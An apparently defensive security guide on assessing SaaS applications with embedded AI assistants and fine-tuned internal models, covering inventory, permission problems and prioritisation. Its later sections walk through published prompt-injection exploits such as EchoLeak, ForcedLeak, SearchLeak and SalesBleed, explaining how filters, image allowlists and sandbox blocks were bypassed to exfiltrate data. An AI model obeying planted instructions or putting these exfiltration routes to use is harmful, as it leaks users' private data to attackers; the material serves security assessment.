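# Assessing the security of SaaS applications with embedded AI models and of fine-tuned internal models

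## Why these models create exposure that ordinary software does not

Organisations now meet AI models in two main ways. Vendors build them into software that the organisation already rents, and the organisation's own teams train existing models further on internal records. In either case, as in any security review, assessors need to establish who could read or change something they should not, and which controls prevent it. But these models break several assumptions that reviewers make about ordinary software, such as the assumption that a program displaying a customer's letter will not follow instructions written in it.

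A SaaS application is software that a vendor runs on its own servers and customers use over the internet, so the vendor can add an AI feature without customers installing anything. For example, a sales team that keeps its records in a customer relationship management (CRM) system might find that a short summary of the staff's notes now appears at the top of every record. Microsoft's *Introducing the new summary experience in Dynamics 365 Sales* describes a similar change, in which AI summaries moved to the top of sales records, on by default, from September 2025. These summaries come from an embedded assistant, a feature of a SaaS application in which a foundation model reads the organisation's data and answers or acts. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others build products on or adapt.

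In the other case, an IT help desk wants a model that drafts replies as its best technicians would. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset, in this case several years of closed tickets. *Protect Data Security When Deploying LLMs* (Farber, 2023) also uses the example of a support model trained on old tickets. Users paste passwords into tickets or explain why they are on sick leave, and all of that goes into the training data unless somebody removes it.

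### How common the two cases are

The best figures on embedded assistants come from the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), an official British government statistic for which Ipsos questioned 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that handled digital data, 41% used AI, and 21% of the AI users had integrated it into existing systems such as an office suite, a CRM or a finance package. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, the figures were 82% and 57%, which together imply that nearly half of large businesses had integrated AI in this way. The true share is probably higher, because respondents can only report features that someone has noticed.

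Fine-tuning is harder to count because the surveys cover broader categories. In the same survey, 6% of AI-using businesses, and 13% of the large ones, used data to develop, train or improve AI or automated decision systems, which includes plenty of statistical modelling unrelated to foundation models. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted in early 2025 for DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, comes a little closer. Of those using AI for language, 71% had bought a ready-made system and 14% had developed one in-house, either from scratch or by adapting existing software. Businesses that fine-tuned a model are an unknown share of that 14%.

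*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with no further training, and five used fine-tuning, three of them only for selected clients. Twenty cases are too few to give a rate, but they are consistent with the surveys, which show that fine-tuning is a minority practice while embedded assistants are becoming normal in large firms. For background only, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

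A hypothetical firm has 3,000 staff and 140 SaaS applications, 38 of which have embedded assistants, including the CRM. Its teams have also fine-tuned 12 models from one shared base model, including the help-desk model. These numbers are meant to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for a typical firm.

### What happens to the data

Suppose a salesperson at the invented firm asks the CRM's assistant what a client complained about last year. Vendors differ in the details, but Microsoft's description of its Microsoft 365 Copilot office assistant and the CRM vendor Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* agree on the main steps.

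1. The application puts the question into a prompt, the text that the model will receive. Often the vendor has written most of this text in advance, as a template with instructions and blanks.
2. The application searches the firm's tenant, which is its separated share of the SaaS application, and copies relevant passages into the prompt. Fetching documents at the time of a question and placing them in the model's input is retrieval, or RAG (retrieval-augmented generation). The search covers only what the signed-in user may open. For documents, that depends on the access control list (ACL), the list of people and groups allowed to read each one.
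3. Some vendors then mask personal details. Salesforce replaces names and card numbers with placeholders in features such as suggested replies, though it has masking switched off for agents.
4. The application sends the finished prompt to the model. The model may run on the servers of a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on the vendor's behalf, such as the vendor's model supplier.
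5. The answer comes back and the application shows it to the user. Microsoft also keeps the exchange in the user's chat history. An assistant with tools may go on to do something, such as updating the record or sending an email.

Processing the client's complaints does not change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), though copies of the complaints may remain in histories and logs.

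Fine-tuning does change the model's weights. The team pairs each old ticket with the reply that closed it. A training program gives the model the ticket, compares the model's predicted reply with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real reply more likely. It does this for the whole collection, usually several times. To save memory and money, a team can leave the base model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The invented firm's 12 models are 12 adapters on one base model.

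*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) shows how much an adapter can take in. In a pilot, a large commercial model needed a prompt of 3,810 tokens (words or pieces of words) to label 34 grammar concepts. The prompt explained the concepts, the awkward cases and the conventions for marking them. A small model with LoRA adapters trained on worked examples did not need this explanation, because the adapters had absorbed the definitions. An adapter trained on help-desk tickets absorbs their contents by the same process.

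### Four differences from ordinary software

Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Old telephone exchanges had the same weakness. They carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could command the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes the fix, a new standard called Signaling System 7 that moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

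A language model has no such separation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In the article's example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may comply. This is called prompt injection, where a model follows text it was given as data as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when, as here, the text is in content the user did not write.

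Salesforce's own worked example shows the difficulty, with the vendor's instructions first in the prompt and the client's chat message a few lines below in the same block of text. Salesforce defends against injection largely by adding further instructions to that prompt. These can lower the odds that an attack works, and Salesforce claims no more than that. David C expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to limit what the model could do if an attack succeeds. Anyone who can get text into the invented firm's CRM, for instance through a web enquiry form, can feed text to its assistant. The help-desk model is exposed in the same way to anyone who can open a ticket.

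The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the assistant can access, and an assistant usually acts with the full permissions of its user. Vendors present this as a safeguard, and it is a partial one. Microsoft explains that Copilot cannot see the whole tenant, only what its user has permission to open. Most people, though, have permission to open far more files than they ever do, such as old project folders or a spreadsheet that somebody once shared with the whole company. The effort of finding those files used to protect them fairly well, but an assistant searches all of them for every question.

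Permission checks also test only the access of the user making the request, although someone else may be directing the model. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe Alice, who uses an assistant to draft a reply to an email in which Bob has hidden instructions. The assistant fetches documents that Alice is allowed to read but Bob is not, and includes their contents in the draft, which Alice sends to him. Every permission check passes because each one tests Alice's access. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The result is exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it, and Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on assistants.

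The model's reach can also extend beyond the application. An OAuth grant is a standing permission that lets one application act on a user's data in another without the user's password. According to Microsoft, when an outside AI service connects to files stored with Microsoft, the user signs in and consents, and the service receives tokens that let it query whatever that user can access. Some services fetch files as they need them. Others copy the files into their own index, and the organisation then has to worry about a second store of its documents on someone else's servers.

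Even after an assessor has traced all this, the vendor can change the model or its reach without the customer installing anything. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft announced in *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) that Copilot could use models running on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The setting was off at first, but 15 days later, on 24 July, it would turn on automatically for eligible customers unless an administrator had objected. Berry (2026), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, reports that the models went live that day for eligible commercial customers. Until then, Copilot's default had been OpenAI models that Microsoft operated.

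Vendors can also change where data is processed. In January 2026 Microsoft turned on models from another supplier, Anthropic, for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK. It later turned them on by default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for tenants created in those places after 25 March 2026, although Microsoft states that the processing takes place outside its EU Data Boundary. Vendors can turn on new AI features by default too. In *Transform customer support with case summary auto-enablement*, Microsoft told customers of its support software that AI case summaries would turn on unless they had opted out of automatic enablement.

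SaaS vendors have always been able to change their products overnight, but a new model may change behaviour in every task at once, including how readily the assistant follows a planted instruction, while the screen looks the same. A test result from June may therefore no longer apply once the vendor has changed the model. The invented firm's fine-tuned models are more stable if it keeps the weights on its own servers, because they then change only when one of its teams changes them.

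Fine-tuned weights carry information from documents but not the documents' access control lists (ACLs), a problem that file servers don't have. When an assistant retrieves a document, the application can check the current ACL first, so a reader removed today can be excluded from tomorrow's search, but training discards the ACL. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on HR records, including pay policies, and then opened to an employee outside HR. Such a model "flattens internal data silos", in their phrase, because the employee can learn what is in the restricted files by asking, without ever opening them.

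Part of this danger is memorisation, where a model retains training text well enough to reproduce it. Testers measure it by planting unique made-up records, called canaries, in the training data. If a canary reappears in the model's output, the model has leaked training data. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can also disclose a policy in paraphrase, which a filter that detects card numbers or known phrases will miss. Such a filter also cannot determine whether an answer came from documents that this particular employee may not read. Bhatt and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product built on their proposed solution, so they have some interest in finding fault with the alternatives. But regardless of their product, an adapter is a file of numbers with no record of which ticket or policy shaped which number.

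### Who can fix what

The exposures have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) notes that a defence against memorisation gives no protection when retrieval is too permissive. Different parties also control different remedies.

| Difference | Applies to | Model supplier | Vendor | Customer |
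|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data share a channel | Both cases | Can train the model to resist planted instructions, without a guarantee | Can restrict what the assistant does after reading outsiders' text | Can switch off actions it does not need; for its own models, must do the vendor's part |
| The assistant has its user's permissions | Embedded assistants; fine-tuned models only if a team connects them to retrieval or tools | No remedy | Can narrow each search to the task | Can correct over-wide permissions and revoke OAuth grants |
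| The vendor can change the model or its reach | Embedded assistants | Can give the vendor notice | Can give notice and an off switch | Can watch the notices, choose settings and test again |
| Weights carry information without ACLs | Fine-tuned models | No remedy | No remedy, unless it trains on customers' data itself | Can choose the training data and who may use the model |

Customers control an embedded assistant's permissions and settings but take much of the rest on trust. Microsoft says that Copilot will surface whatever a user has permission to view, and that customers are responsible for getting those permissions right. Customers benefit from the vendor's agreements with model suppliers but do not negotiate them. Salesforce explains in *Trust Layer* that suppliers such as OpenAI have committed not to retain Salesforce customers' data. Microsoft also binds its subprocessors by contract,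 but some are on by default, so it advises customers to check the setting.

When a firm fine-tunes a model, the supplier is responsible only for the base model. The hypothetical firm chose the tickets, trained the adapter and decided who could query it, so the firm must deal with any password that appears in a drafted reply. Deleting the ticket that contained the password does not change the adapter. The dependable remedy, as Farber observed in 2023, is to delete the model and train a new one without that ticket.

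## Finding every model in use and what it can reach

The invented firm found its 38 applications with embedded assistants and 12 fine-tuned models by taking an inventory. Most organisations would start an inventory from their existing list of approved applications and network traffic logs. Both are useful, but they miss many embedded assistants.

### Why the usual records fall short

A list of approved applications describes each application as it was on the day somebody approved it. Zendesk (2026), which sells software for handling support tickets, announced on 16 April that AI summaries of tickets would go live on 5 and 6 May for customers on its Professional plans and above. The summaries would turn on automatically, and customers who objected had to fill in a form. In *Stop switching AI features on without us asking (Copilot Ticket Summaries)* (2026), a post on Zendesk's user forum, one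 customer complained that their company had already tried the summaries and decided not to buy them. That company's software list could have correctly recorded its decision not to buy the summaries while they were running.

A vendor can also expand what a feature reaches after a customer has approved it. The previous autumn, Zendesk (2025) had begun storing the summaries in a ticket field that reports and other programs can read. About a week later, it extended the summaries from public replies to internal notes, the comments that support staff write for each other. Anyone who approved the feature that August approved a tool that summarized what the customer could already see, but by mid-October it could put staff's private comments into a report.

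Security teams seem to know about the gap. *What AI Risks Are Hiding in Your Apps?* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 71% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using embedded AI features without the necessary risk review. The security vendor Zscaler wrote the post, and the 71% includes leaders who only suspected such use, so the figure is better evidence of worry than of how often it happens.

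Network monitoring fails for a different reason. Many firms route web traffic through a proxy or a cloud access security broker (CASB), which compares the traffic with a catalogue of known applications. When a salesperson asks the CRM's assistant a question, the browser sends it to the CRM vendor's address, as with any other CRM request. The vendor's servers then contact the model supplier over a connection that bypasses the firm's network, so the firm's log contains only ordinary CRM use. AppOmni, which sells an alternative to CASBs, gives much the same explanation of why they miss AI features inside approved applications. Its commercial interest doesn't weaken the explanation, which follows from the route the data takes.

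Detection software on staff laptops does not help either. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built a detector for unapproved AI agents on Windows machines, but they excluded agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud because these leave no trace on the laptop. Network logs and laptop scans are still useful for other purposes, such as finding staff who use public chatbots or scripts that call a model. A network log records a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, so an approved application and a homemade script can look identical. Canale and Soulis's detector also examines the program. On a small test bench, it found all 12 synthetic agents in most runs, but a scan caught an agent that ran intermittently only about one time in three.

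### Finding embedded assistants

The better evidence is inside the applications and in what their vendors publish. For each of its 140 applications, the invented firm reads the release notes published since the last review. It searches for words such as "summary", "assist" and "suggested" as well as "AI", and it looks for new powers as well as new features. For example, Zendesk (2026) mentioned in its March release notes that administrators could pre-approve certain low-risk actions for the assistant to carry out automatically.

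Release notes can suggest what to check, but they may not describe the reader's own account. Zendesk (2026) turned on another AI feature on 18 February only for customers on six groups of servers. Notices can also conflict. ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor* reports that Microsoft announced in one notice that OpenAI's models would be turned on automatically in Copilot, but described them as opt-in in another.

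The assessor therefore checks each product's setting rather than assuming a default. Boswell, writing on ServiceNow's website, says customers must activate the company's AI features. According to Okta's *Enable AI*, AI summaries are on by default in a product that firms use to review their staff's access rights. The "smart features" in Google's Workspace office suite are off by default for organisations based in Europe or Japan and on for everyone else.

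A setting may also not apply to the whole organisation. Google lets users override their administrator's default. In a request to the e-signature company DocuSign, *AI functionality should be an account setting, not a user setting*, UserHere (2026) complained of having to make sure that each user switched the AI off. In these cases the administrator's screen is not enough, and the assessor has to check individual accounts.

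Vendors sometimes remove the switch that turns an AI feature off. Databricks, a data-analysis platform, has features that run on models hosted by partner companies and are on by default. It is phasing out the switch on its settings page, and customers who have these features on can no longer turn them off there. For now they have to use a programming interface, and once the setting is gone they will have to ask their account team. It is worth recording who can change a setting, and how, along with its current value.

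Next, the firm exports its OAuth grants from its office suite and larger SaaS applications. For each grant, it records who approved it, what the outside application can read or change, and when it was last active. This finds AI tools that never went through purchasing and connectors that join two approved applications without review. AppOmni recommends disabling agents that have been idle for 90 days or more. This is sensible because anyone who breaches the company holding a forgotten grant can use it to get in. Old grants need particular attention. For example, according to Zendesk's *Release notes through 2026-05-01* (2026), Zendesk began enforcing default expiry times for access tokens on 30 April 2026, but only for newly created OAuth clients (the registrations through which outside programs connect).

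Many vendors also publish a list of their subprocessors. The firm saves a dated copy every quarter and compares it with the last one. A new AI company on the list suggests a new feature or a new destination for an existing feature's data. The comparison can give some warning. For example, Berry dates OpenAI's addition to Microsoft's subprocessors to June 2026, some weeks before the models went live in customers' accounts.

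But a list can be vague or incomplete. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, found five whose policies named specific AI providers and nine whose policies used only generic language. Rosebud's policy named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. The researchers recorded the app's traffic and saw it fetch a configuration file that also listed Gemma, a Google model. Other companies can host Gemma, so this does not prove that Google received anyone's diary, but a reader of the policy would not have known about the model.

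Finally, the assessor talks to the business owner of each application, the person who runs it for a department. The assessor should ask whether the application summarises, drafts or suggests anything, what people have connected to it, and who outside the firm can put text into it. The question about outside text matters a great deal later, and an IT administrator often can't answer it. These questions are better than "Do you use AI?" because some people may not think of a summary box as AI, and others may not admit to using it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI at work.

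The invented firm's record for its CRM looks like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of sales operations |
| AI features | Record summaries: vendor switched on, March 2026. Questions and email drafts: firm switched on, May 2026 |
| Setting | Applies to the whole account; only two administrators can change it; checked 2 November 2026 |
| Model suppliers | Two on the subprocessor list, one of them new since August; vendor does not publish model versions |
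| Data it can read | Every client record, note and contract that the signed-in user can open |
| Text from outsiders | Web enquiry form; incoming email |
| Ways to send data out | Email drafts, which the user sends; possibly images in answers (not yet tested) |
| What it can change | Contact details and deal stage, without confirmation |
| OAuth grants | Calendar; company document store |

The entry "not yet tested" is deliberate. An assessor who leaves a gap blank may later read it as a "no".

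### Recording the firm's own models

The assessor has to look for signs of training and use to find models that a firm's own teams have trained, because no vendor announces them. Cloud accounts list training jobs and deployed models, and bills show who has rented graphics processors. Shared storage may hold adapters, which common fine-tuning tools save as a weights file alongside a small configuration file naming the base model. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the monitoring logs that engineers already keep for diagnosing faults. A log entry can show which program called which model and what documents the program retrieved before the call. Comparing these entries with the firm's register should expose undeclared models, but only where a team has set up logging.

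The record can follow a published format. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of a program's components, and G7 guidance from May 2026, led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies, extended the idea to AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the format covers how each model's weights were produced and where its datasets came from. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes fields for the owner's contact details and a description of any fine-tuning.

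*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes two fields that are especially useful here. The first is a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A version name alone is weaker evidence because someone can put different weights behind the same name. The second describes the training data and its access conditions. For an internal model, the access conditions should be a copy of the ACLs on the day of training, because the adapter doesn't store ACLs and those on the file server will change.

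The part about the base model will often stay partly empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Only 38,542 of the records, or 39%, listed any training datasets, and only 211 had a description with real content. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. A firm can't fill these gaps from outside, but it can write "not published" and consider the missing information when choosing its next base model.

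Here is the invented firm's record for the help-desk model:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | IT service manager |
| Base model | Version name and file hash on record; training data not published |
| Adapter | LoRA, trained 14 February 2026; file hash on record |
| Training data | 40,000 closed tickets, 2022–2025; nobody removed passwords or health details |
| ACLs on the day of training | 38,000 general tickets: all 50 technicians. 2,000 HR tickets: 6 technicians |
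| Users | All 50 technicians |
| Connected tools | Ticket system: reads the new ticket and writes a draft, which a technician sends |
| Text from outsiders | Contractors and former staff can open tickets by email |
| Retirement date | 28 February 2027 |

Two rows of this record already show a problem, because all 50 technicians can query the model but 44 of them could not open the HR tickets that helped to train it. An adapter keeps working after everyone has forgotten it, so the record includes a retirement date by which somebody must decide whether the model is still worth keeping.

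### Deciding what to examine first

The firm now has 50 records and can't test everything at once. A good way to sort them comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model:

1. The model has access to private data.
2. It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
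3. It has some way to send data out.

The attack works only if a planted instruction reaches the model, the model has access to something worth stealing, and the stolen data can get back to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, even if the model would still obey the instruction. An assessor can therefore sort models by checking the records for the three conditions, without knowing how well a particular model resists attack.

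Assessors most often get the third condition wrong. An assistant that can't send email may still be able to display an image from the web. If a planted instruction makes the model put client names into the image's web address, the user's browser sends those names to the server's owner when it requests the image. A link works the same way when the user clicks it. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) describes a Salesforce agent that met all three conditions through a public web form, the firm's sales leads and an image link.

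The answers also depend on settings. In April, Microsoft (2026) introduced a setting that controls whether Copilot can reach business data in Dataverse, the database behind many of Microsoft's business applications. In July, Microsoft (2026) moved and extended another setting, which controls Copilot's use of web content. When web content is on, the second condition holds even if no outsider can write to the firm's own files.

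The invented firm applies the test to four of its applications:

| Application (invented) | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Yes: client records | Yes: web form, email | Yes, until tests rule out images | 3 |
| Recruitment tool | Yes: applicants' details, interview notes | Yes: CVs | No: plain text, shown only to recruiters | 2 |
| Intranet search | Yes: internal documents | No: only staff add pages | No: plain text | 1 |
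| Design tool | No: brochures for publication | Yes: comments from outside agencies | Yes: loads images from the web | 2 |
| Design tool with a connector to the document store | Yes: any file the user can open | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The firm should assess the CRM before the design tool, because the most sensitive thing an attacker could steal from the design tool is a brochure the firm is about to publish. That changes if a designer connects the tool to the company's document store to avoid copying text across, which takes one consent screen and no change by the tool's vendor. A comment from anyone at an outside agency can then reach an assistant that reads the designer's files and can load an image from any address, which could send the files' contents to an attacker. The new connection may appear only in the list of OAuth grants, so the firm should repeat the test whenever that list changes.

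Willison gives a similar warning about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. He notes that vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route by which data could leave, but they can't do that for a combination a customer has put together.

Two assistants can also meet the conditions jointly when neither does alone. AppOmni describes attacks in which planted text leads one agent to recruit a more powerful one. In a simpler version, one assistant summarises an outsider's message into a shared field, and another assistant that can send data out reads that field. An instruction planted in the message may survive the summary. The assessor should count text as untrusted if an outsider originally wrote it, whichever program delivered it. The "no" for the intranet search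 also depends on who wrote the text, and becomes a "yes" once somebody uploads a supplier's document.

### What the three conditions miss

An attacker may want to change data rather than steal it. The recruitment tool meets only two conditions, but it can also move a candidate to the interview stage. A line hidden in a CV could make it do so without any data leaving the firm. Willison acknowledged this gap in November 2025, writing that his test "only covers the risk of data exfiltration".

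Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test to deal with it. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". The recruitment tool has all three, so the firm would need a person to approve its decisions or some other reliable check.

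Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram originally labelled agents "safe" if they processed untrustworthy inputs and could change things but had no sensitive access. Willison argued that such agents can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters, so an agent without such access can change only unimportant things. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

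The rule works on Ayzenberg's reading, but the assessor still has to decide which systems matter and may overlook those that hold nothing secret. The design tool's brochures are not secret, but if the assistant can edit them, a planted comment could make it change a price just before printing. On this reading, the brochures are therefore sensitive even without the connector.

Neither test covers leaks between colleagues, such as the invented firm's intranet search quoting a salary spreadsheet that somebody had shared too widely. Such a leak involves no attacker or planted instruction, and nothing leaves the firm. The help-desk model can leak in the same way if it uses an HR ticket to draft a reply for one of the 44 technicians. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes.

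The invented firm therefore also asks, for each record, what the model could change and whether it could show an employee something the firm meant to keep from them. The answers change the order considerably. The intranet search came last under Willison's test, but all 3,000 staff can use it and nobody has checked which files they can open, so the firm examines it straight after the CRM. The recruitment tool also moves up because of what it can change. The firm rates how serious each problem is once the tests are done.

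## Testing whether an embedded assistant can be made to leak data

The invented firm's record for its CRM still shows that no one has tested whether the assistant can send data out through images in its answers. Researchers have published detailed accounts of leaks from comparable assistants, including several safeguards that sounded reassuring but did not work. These accounts are the best guide to what the firm should test.

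### How a leak happens

The published leaks share a pattern of three steps, one for each condition in Willison's test.

1. Outside text gets in. The attacker puts an instruction into something the assistant will read, such as an email, a web form or a link.
2. The assistant reads private data with the user's permissions. The model follows the planted instruction and looks up whatever it asks for, often while answering an ordinary question from the user.
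3. The answer triggers a request that carries the data out. The model writes the data into a web address, which a browser or server then requests.

Willison recognised this pattern in a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and remarked that a dozen other products had already had it (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, June 2025).

The third step often needs no click, because browsers load images automatically. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to click a link or open a message. Someone usually still has to use the assistant, but only as they normally would.

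The table below compares seven findings in three vendors' products. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on CRM records. Rovo is an assistant from Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira and the document tool Confluence. The two Rovo findings are RovoBlast and the one reported in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

| Finding and date of disclosure | Entry point | Control that failed | What the user did | Fix | Real exploitation |
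|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Copilot, June 2025 | Email | Filter for planted instructions | Used Copilot normally | Reported January 2025; fixed by June | None, according to Microsoft |
| ForcedLeak, Agentforce, September 2025 | Web enquiry form | List of trusted image sites, one of which had expired | Asked the agent about the enquiry | Reported 28 July; fixed by 8 September | None reported |
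| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search, June 2026 | Link that filled in the search box | Clean-up of the answer, which came too late; list of trusted image sites | Clicked the link | Fixed in early June, before disclosure | None reported |
| RovoBlast, Rovo, August 2026 | Link that filled in the chat box | Weak guardrails, with no warning or confirmation | Clicked the link | Fixed by 10 August | None reported |
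| PromptArmor's finding, Rovo, August 2026 | Uploaded file | Web-search switch that left the page-opening tool on | Uploaded the file and asked a question | Reported 23 May; still unfixed at publication | None reported |
| SalesBleed, Agentforce, September 2026 | Web enquiry form | Filter on outgoing web addresses | Nothing beyond normal use of the agent | Reported in June; fixed 18 August | None reported |
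| ReLeak, Copilot, December 2026 | Email | Filter for planted instructions; network block on code | Used Copilot normally | Reported 29 July to 20 August; fixed 17 September to 15 November | None known to its finders |

"None reported" is a weaker statement than it may appear. It doesn't mean that anyone searched the logs for an attack and found nothing.

### SearchLeak, one AI flaw and two old web flaws

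Copilot Enterprise Search uses a company's emails, meetings and files to answer questions. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains how the security company Varonis combined three flaws to make Copilot send some of that material to an outside server after one click.

The first flaw was in how the search page handled links. Many search pages let a link include the search terms, so that people can share a search. Copilot's page passed those terms to the model, which treated them as instructions as well as a query. An attacker could therefore write a link that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image, without the victim typing anything.

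Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection and had already used it on the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Reprompt extracted the victim's name, location and details from their chat history, and continued after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, but the same technique then worked on the business product. A filter that inspects only retrieved documents would not catch this technique, because the attacker's text arrives in place of the user's question.

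The second flaw was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two events happened first. An answer could contain HTML, the code from which browsers build pages, so Microsoft wrapped answers in a block that makes the browser show any code as plain text. But it added the wrapping only when the answer was complete, and Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it. Until the wrapping was added, the browser treated any code in the answer as part of the page, so it had already requested the image by then.

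The third flaw was in the list of permitted image sites. A web application can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the sites that the page may load images and other content from. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was. When a user searches by image, Bing's servers fetch the picture from any address in the request. The victim's browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The policy governs only the browser, so it did not restrict Bing's servers. Getting a trusted server to make a request on an attacker's behalf is called server-side request forgery.

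The timing and Bing problems are types of flaw that web security specialists have known about for years. Neither was much use to an attacker here until the first flaw let outsiders put an image into Copilot's answer. Without the timing flaw, the wrapping would have made the image harmless, and without the Bing flaw, the policy would have blocked the request. An assessor who found either of these two flaws alone might reasonably have called it minor, so it makes sense to test the whole route from planted text to outside server as well as its parts.

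Varonis's demonstration extracted the title of one email. Email titles sometimes contain login codes, and the same method could reach any email, meeting or file that the victim could search. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so link filters were unlikely to block it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June, before the disclosure on 15 June, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Microsoft called the flaw critical, but The Hacker News (2026), in its report on SearchLeak, notes that the numerical severity scores were lower and inconsistent.

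### Safeguards that failed in the other cases

Microsoft has a filter meant to catch planted instructions before Copilot acts on them. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes how an email with carefully chosen formatting got past it in the EchoLeak attack. About 18 months later, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Copilot that began with an email. Microsoft's protections failed to stop any of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The email could sit unread until the user asked Copilot a work question that led it to retrieve the message. Filtering planted instructions is difficult because an attacker can phrase them in endless ways and needs only one version to get through.

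Lists of permitted addresses have failed too. ForcedLeak began with the description field of a public web form. Salesforce's CSP should have blocked images from unknown sites, but it still allowed a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at the security company Noma bought this trusted domain for about $5, according to The Hacker News. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates the patches to no later than 8 September. According to Willison, Salesforce first corrected the CSP and then added Trusted URLs, a control that stops its agents from producing links to addresses that aren't on an approved list.

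SalesBleed got past Trusted URLs the following year, using the same kind of web form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the data left through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the server behind a web address. Before a browser can load anything from a site, a computer has to look up the site's name, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. If the name contains stolen data, the owner can receive it even if the browser never loads the page. Researchers from the security company Zenity took company names and deal sizes, and they say they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach.

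Other safeguards covered less than their names suggested. Atlassian lets an organisation turn off web search for Rovo, but PromptArmor found that the tool that opens web pages stayed on. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file made Rovo add the contents of Jira tickets and Confluence documents to a web address and open it without asking the user. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no network access, but the code still sent data out. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that this network block was documented. An assessor who relied on Atlassian's settings page or Microsoft's documentation would have recorded a control that didn't stop data from leaking.

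Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that Rovo accepted text from a link into the chat without warning or confirmation, and that one click was usually enough to make it collect sensitive material. Rovo's research agent, which browses websites by itself, could then post that material publicly. Atlassian has fixed the flaw, but customers can't remove Rovo completely.

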